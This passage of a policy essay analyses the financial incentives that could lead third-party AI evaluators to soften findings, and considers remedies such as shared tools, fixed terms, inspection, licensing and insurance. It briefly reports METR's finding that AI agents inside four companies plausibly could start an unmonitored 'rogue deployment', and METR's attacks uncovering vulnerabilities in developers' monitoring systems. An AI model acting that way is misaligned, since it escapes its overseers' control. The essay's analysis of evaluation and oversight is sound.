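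Shared tools would save a different part of the cost. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field in which auditors lacked common standards and tools. Inspect, open-source testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, is one exception. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) scored four test records on whether they held enough information to support a decision. The two in Inspect's format or a similar one scored 0.67 and 0.83 out of 1, and the two in generic formats scored 0.46. The evidence is thin because one of the better records was synthetic and another came from a mock model, but it suggests that a common format can make results easier for a second evaluator to use.

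The next table starts from the example with φ at 0.25. In the second row, AI agents cut the cost of family and version work by 80 percent. In the third, standard contracts and tools halve the developer-specific work and the switching cost.

| Case | K | φ | S | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $200,000 | 0.25 | $50,000 | $95,238 |
| AI agents do most of the engineering | $80,000 | 0.53 | $50,000 | $87,619 |
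| Standard contracts and tools | $175,000 | 0.17 | $25,000 | $52,381 |

Agents reduce an evaluator's setup costs by 60 percent but reduce its stake in keeping the client by only 8 percent, because most of the costs they save would not have carried over to the next model. Standardisation reduces setup costs by much less but cuts that stake by 45 percent.

### Auditing the company instead of the model

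Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's security, governance and internal use of AI as well as its models. They suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and checking models when a release or an incident calls for it. At their third level of assurance, the lead auditor would stay for several years.

Such audits would raise φ because a company's committees, security rules and staff usually outlast a model. An auditor that has learned who can stop a release, and whether anyone ever has, can use that knowledge for the next release too. Rival auditors learn little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published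 report. A competitor could read METR's conclusions there but would have to gather most of that evidence itself.

Setup costs would rise at the same time. Suppose a yearly audit of a whole developer has a start-up cost of $1 million, 80 percent of which carries over to the following year, and a switching cost of $250,000. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the stake is ($800,000 + $250,000)/1.1, or about $955,000. That is ten times the stake of the evaluator that tests one model at a time with φ at 0.25.

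The true share might be lower, because AI companies reorganise often and a developer that fixes the weaknesses an auditor has found makes part of the auditor's knowledge obsolete. But long familiarity also lets an auditor notice when practice departs from written policy, so an audit designed to keep φ low would probably miss more. If the developer can't end a multi-year contract early, the auditor's stake is safe until renewal, when it again depends on the developer's decision.

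## What an AI evaluator stands to lose, and what would reduce it

The stakes calculated so far come from fees, but some AI evaluators charge developers nothing. They do get confidential information and early access to models, and a developer can withhold both next time, just as a company can hire a different auditor.

### Who pays for AI evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and how they tested it. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68 percent were internal, leaving an average of just over two others per card. The same outside organisations appear in different developers' cards, and developers fund some of the organisations that help evaluate them. Most of the known funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study covers only what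 evaluators and funders disclose, so developers may fund more of this work than it shows.

An evaluator that depends on developers' fees is in much the same position as DeAngelo's auditor. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an evaluator that needs continuous demand from AI companies has a reason to produce favourable assessments.

METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept model access and a significant quantity of free tokens, the units of text used to measure model use, and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It promises to disclose in each assessment any conflict of interest it could not remove.

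METR obtained funding commitments of around $71 million on these terms in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. A developer can't take those commitments away, but its decisions about METR's access could affect what donors give next.

### Access as a quasi-rent in kind

In DeAngelo's model, an auditor is better off losing a client whose fee stays below the auditor's recurring cost. Counting only fees, an evaluator that charges nothing is always in that position. If it still wants to continue, the access must be worth more to it than the evaluation costs.

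Access can help an evaluator's research, reputation and fundraising. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access unprecedented. Nobody could have done the same work with public models alone, and donors may well give more to an organisation that can do it.

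Suppose a donor-funded evaluator spends $200,000 evaluating each new model from one developer, and early access brings in $225,000 of donations that it would not otherwise get. Its quasi-rent is $25,000 per model. At the discount rate of 5 percent per release used earlier, its stake is $500,000, about five times the $95,238 stake of the fee-charging evaluator whose setup work mostly expires with each model. If access brought in only $190,000, the donor-funded evaluator would save money by stopping the evaluations, and the developer would have no financial leverage over it. All these figures are invented.

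Competition on price would remove most of this surplus. Evaluators that valued access would charge the developer less, until only the stake from start-up and switching costs remained. But a fee cannot easily fall below zero, because an evaluator that paid a developer for access would look compromised. Once the fee is zero, evaluators can compete only by accepting worse terms, such as a shorter test or more say for the developer over the published text. This kind of low-balling could damage the report directly, whereas a low first audit fee only costs the auditor money.

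Some of the value of access isn't financial. People at a safety nonprofit may want access because they expect the next model to be more dangerous than this one and want to test it. They are probably harder to influence with money, but they have a respectable reason to soften today's report. A blunt one might leave nobody outside the company to test the next model.

METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced the project's design, including a "silent exit option" for participants. If that option let a company withdraw without public notice, as the name suggests, readers of a report on four companies cannot tell whether a fifth dropped out after seeing its results. This shows that the need for access shaped the process, but not that METR changed a finding.

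Brundage and colleagues say that when an assessment uses non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, its scope and what the evaluator publishes. They add that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

### Developers that can do without an evaluator

A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to hire another, so its threat to do so is credible only if it expects the successor to be more lenient. Most AI developers have not been required to hire an outside evaluator, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's last report can test the next model itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that, in its framework, OpenAI commits to outside evaluation only where it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and even then only "when available and feasible".

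Suppose an unwelcome report would cost a developer $10 million, and its present evaluator has a 30 percent chance of writing one. The expected cost is $3 million. If having no outside evaluation would cost the developer $2 million in lost trust, it would save an expected $1 million by dropping the evaluator. If the law required an outside evaluation, the developer would have to hire a replacement, and one who was equally likely to write an unwelcome report would save it nothing. Compulsory evaluation can therefore protect an evaluator from being dropped, even when the developer still chooses the evaluator, provided that no more lenient one is available.

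The developer can also limit an evaluator's work without dismissing the evaluator, by offering access three days before the launch or not replying to an e-mail. An older METR post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, lists companies' willingness to give access among the factors that would determine how much auditing METR did.

### Unwelcome findings that METR published

METR has published conclusions that developers are unlikely to have wanted. Its Frontier Risk Report found that AI agents working inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people knowing.

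The companies did not control that conclusion. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. These terms were better than those for its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation about a month later, which needed OpenAI's approval.

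A company still has some influence if it controls the evidence, because an unwelcome conclusion is easier to dismiss when the best examples are missing. METR says that the public report omits several details that supported its main claims and doesn't tell readers about each omission. It also says that deciding which omissions mattered was a subjective judgment.

A client's response to an unwelcome report is better evidence of the dismissal effect, d. In March 2026 METR announced that its attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems had uncovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept working with METR, which published a review of one of the company's risk reports in May, a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and two more reviews in October and November. OpenAI allowed a similar attack on its own monitoring, and in October METR published the new vulnerabilities it had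 found.

This record makes a high value of d unlikely for findings of that kind. But a company that invites people to attack its monitoring presumably wants to hear about weak points and can fix them. A finding that delayed a launch by two months would be a harder test. The Frontier Risk Report also covered four rivals at once, so none was put at much of a disadvantage to the others. METR, with $71 million in new commitments, can survive a refusal that might close a smaller evaluator.

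Testing models after public release, as METR did in its reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models, can partly reduce an evaluator's dependence on the developer. In the invented example, suppose an evaluator that lost early access could test the public version of each model at the same cost and attract $215,000 in donations for it. It would still make $15,000 per model, so losing early access would cost it only $10,000 per model, and its stake would fall from $500,000 to $200,000. But the results would come too late to affect the release, and the evaluator would learn nothing about models that a company uses only internally.

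### An evaluator with five clients

A financial auditor with thirty other clients can be honest out of concern for them alone, under the values used earlier (d = 0.3, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.2). There aren't thirty companies building the most capable models. With five equal clients, bending pays when

0.3Q > 0.05 × (L + 0.2 × 4Q)

which simplifies to

L < 5.2Q

The damages, penalties and other losses from discovery must therefore exceed 5.2 times the stake to deter the evaluator. This threshold is about $495,000 for the fee-charging evaluator, whose stake is $95,238, and $2.6 million for the donor-funded one, whose stake is $500,000. The next table changes one value at a time for the donor-funded evaluator.

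| Case | Multiple of the stake | L needed to deter bending |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 5.2 | $2,600,000 |
| d = 0.1 | 1.2 | $600,000 |
| p = 0.01 | 29.2 | $14,600,000 |
| p = 0.2 | 0.7 | $350,000 |
| δ = 1 | 2 | $1,000,000 |
| Stake of $200,000 | 5.2 | $1,040,000 |

Even an evaluator that would lose all its other clients if caught would need to face a further penalty of twice the stake to stay honest. The risk of losing other clients, which DeAngelo argued keeps a large firm honest, is a weak safeguard in a market this small.

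Donors can supply the missing penalty by giving less after a scandal. Suppose the evaluator expects future donations with a present value of $30 million and would lose a fifth of them if a scandal broke. Its loss from discovery, L, is then $6 million, and it reports the problem. If it expects only $10 million, L is $2 million, and it does not report it. Donor funding removes the fee from what the evaluator has at stake, and it also raises L, but only if donors find out and care. If a few funders provide most of the money, each could also threaten to withdraw its share to get the conclusions it prefers.

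The inequality leaves out how other developers react to an honest report. Suppose an unwelcome finding about one developer raises the chance of losing each of the other four by 5 percentage points, because they fear the same treatment. The expected cost of reporting then rises from 0.3Q to 0.5Q, and L must exceed 9.2 times the stake. An honest report could also make other developers more likely to stay, since a developer confident in its model gains more from an evaluator with a reputation for bluntness.

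Nobody knows the real value of any of these inputs. Estimating Q requires knowing which donations and research depended on access to a particular company. No public register records who asked for access and was refused, so d is a guess informed by a few cases like METR's. The chance of discovery is hard to estimate because outsiders can seldom repeat a test on an unreleased version or check confidential evidence. L and δ would become clearer only after an evaluator was caught distorting a report and its donors and clients responded.

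### Shared tools, handover files and standard contracts

Making evaluators easier to replace lowers K and S. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments support public tools and accreditation, and act as brokers between evaluators and companies. Standard contracts could reduce the cost of lawyers' time. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring and negotiating the agreements for the four-company project. METR staff have contributed to AEF-1, which METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

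These measures help when the evaluator charges fees. In the earlier example, standard contracts and tools cut the evaluator's stake from $95,238 to $52,381, so its expected loss from reporting falls from $28,571 to $15,714. The developer would also find it easier to leave, which may raise d, but d would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.55 to cancel the gain.

The donor-funded evaluator gets no such benefit, because it collects no fees from which to recover K and S, and its $500,000 stake comes from access. If easier replacement raises d from 0.3 to 0.35, its expected loss from reporting rises from $150,000 to $175,000. Standard contracts would help this evaluator only if they included guarantees on access or publication as well as saving legal fees.

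A handover file containing the outgoing evaluator's setup notes and the confidential answers it had obtained would save the successor part of K. It would also let the successor compare what the last evaluator knew with what it published. If this raised the chance of discovery from 5 to 10 percent, the required L would fall from 5.2 to 2.2 times the stake, even if the stake stayed the same. Developers would have to agree to the transfer, because the most useful contents are their secrets.

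### Fixed terms and published dismissals

A developer could promise an evaluator access to its next three models. The effect depends on whether the agreement is renewable. Suppose the donor-funded evaluator has just reported on the first of the three. If the agreement is renewable, access to the next two models is safe, but the evaluator could still lose all later access, which is worth $453,515 today, or 91 percent of the original stake. If it is not renewable, the evaluator has only the next two models left, worth $46,485, and the developer cannot withdraw access to them.

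A renewable term may still lower d, because the developer decides a year or more after the unwelcome report, when the anger has faded and other people may be in charge. A non-renewable term works more reliably, and Italian auditors seemed stricter towards the end of theirs. But it would force developers to part with experienced evaluators in a field that has few of them. It would also shrink the evaluator's stakes in its other clients, which help deter it from misreporting.

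Disclosure is a cheaper way to lower d. Listed companies in the United States must disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. AI developers could similarly list in each system card any evaluators that tested the previous model but not the new one, and explain why. A pending bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require developers to publish how far they used a third party to assess each new model, but not to explain why an evaluator was no longer used.

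Such a rule would be easy to evade. A company could say there was no time before the launch, which is sometimes true, and an evaluator given two days instead of two weeks would still appear on the list. Disclosure would also need to cover the length and depth of access. Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

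### Inspection and liability

Deeper access improves an evaluation but can make it harder to check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems, and argues for placing assessors where they can see those systems. Hardly anyone else could tell whether such an assessor's report was accurate, so an inaccurate report would be less likely to be discovered unless someone with equal access inspected the work.

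The FRONTIER Act would create such an inspector. The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security could order a new assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. Verifiers and the largest developers would have to keep unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the required L from 5.2 to 0.7 times the stake, so frequent re-testing could deter evaluators more than a heavy fine they don't expect to pay.

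The bill goes in the opposite direction on liability. A licensed verifier would be immune from suits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, a small nonprofit that honestly overlooked a danger could face claims for billions, and few would take the work. But a verifier that knowingly hid a weakness could also escape liability for a cyberattack that destroyed property and hurt nobody. Brundage and colleagues favour a narrower protection for good-faith work, conditional on following best practice and drafted to avoid a liability gap.

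The main penalty under the bill would be loss of the licence. A verifier with five equal clients would then lose all five stakes, or 5Q. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent, a verifier that doesn't report a problem expects to lose 0.25Q, slightly less than the 0.3Q it expects to lose by reporting it. Reporting becomes the better financial choice once the chance of discovery exceeds 6 percent, and the power to order new assessments might well raise the chance above that level.

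The bill also makes it safer for verifiers to report problems. If a verified model later proves unacceptably dangerous, the verifier can keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A cautious verifier might then fill its reports with every conceivable warning, making the serious ones harder to find.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

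If a regulator assigned the evaluator and the developer had to admit it, the developer could no longer punish an unwelcome report. That would reduce d to zero, so the size of the evaluator's stake would no longer matter. Central payment, which the Gujarat trial combined with random assignment, would help much less on its own. A donor-funded evaluator already receives no fee from the AI developer, so a developer that paid into a common pool but still decided whom to admit could still punish that evaluator by refusing it access.

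The evaluator would then depend on the regulator. A government that wants its country's companies to release models quickly may dislike bad news as much as the companies do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, which suggests that an official who assigns evaluators should not also be able to drop one because of its conclusions. Random assignment would help, but the field is small and specialised, and an expert in whether models scheme against their developers cannot fill in for an expert in biological weapons.

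Public selection has precedents. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a study of auditing in nine industries, where public bodies, or private firms appointed by public bodies, tended to do more of the work when risks were high and information was sensitive. According to the study, too much public involvement may also make evaluation less efficient. A regulator could limit its role to choosing which private evaluators do the technical work.

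### Who selects and pays under current laws and proposals

Recent laws and bills mostly let the developer choose its evaluator. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The next table compares the FRONTIER Act, Connecticut's pilot programme and the EU's code of practice.

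| Scheme | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can withdraw its approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | No licence needed |
| FRONTIER Act, ongoing verification | Developer, among licensed organisations | Typically the developer | Commerce Department |
| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer, among up to five approved organisations | Typically the developer | State consumer-protection department |
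| EU code of practice | Developer | No specific rule | No licence needed |

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would require a yearly audit of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The verifier would send its reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not bargain over the final text before the government saw it.

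The bill forbids a developer to make payment for the yearly audit depend on the result, but still lets it replace the auditor because of the result, which is the threat DeAngelo described. The sections on licensed verifiers also don't set a minimum term or require a reason for changing verifiers, although the Commerce Department could add such rules when it writes the conflict-of-interest regulations. The bill would also require Congress's audit agency to report every year on the market for verifiers and on how independent they are from the industry.

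Connecticut's governor signed the state's pilot into law in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. The programme will run from July 2027 to June 2030, according to an April analysis by the state legislature's research office (OLR, 2026). A developer that wins verification can use it as evidence when sued over an injury or property damage caused by its model, unless it misled the verifier or ignored a required correction. That gives developers a reason to take part, but also to prefer the approved verifier that is easiest to satisfy. The state can withdraw a verifier's approval if a model it verified causes harm that reveals a material deficiency in the verifier's methods.

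OLR's analysis does not mention payment. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers in Connecticut and under the FRONTIER Act. The same was true of California's SB 813, which failed in 2026.

In July 2025, the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with its AI Act. The code includes evaluation by third parties. A developer that signs it finds and appoints the evaluators itself, and no public fund pays the evaluators.

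Competition among licensed private verifiers keeps standards high only if whoever chooses the verifier wants high standards. In New York, car inspection garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Supporters of private verifiers argue that competition will keep standards high, and that the verifiers know the technology better than any agency.

### Letting insurers bear the loss

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative. An insurer that accepts a lenient evaluation may have to pay for the resulting harm from its own capital. Developers would still choose their insurer, and the insurer would still want to keep them as customers, but L would be far larger than an evaluator could pay.

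Suppose an insurer has a $2 million stake in a developer and would pay $100 million if a hidden weakness led to a claim. With d at 0.3, insisting on a repair costs the insurer an expected $600,000 in lost business. If the weakness has a 5 percent chance of causing the claim, ignoring it costs an expected $5 million, so the insurer insists. If the chance is 0.1 percent, ignoring it costs an expected $100,000, so the insurer gains by saying nothing. The two costs are equal at 0.6 percent.

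Insurance would therefore work best against harms that are fairly likely and that a policy covers in full. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident, and an insurer whose policy had a $100 million limit would bear less than a tenth of that damage. Insurers may not want even that much exposure. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle requests from insurers about excluding AI risks from their policies, because requiring insurance achieves little if the policies leave out the harms that matter.
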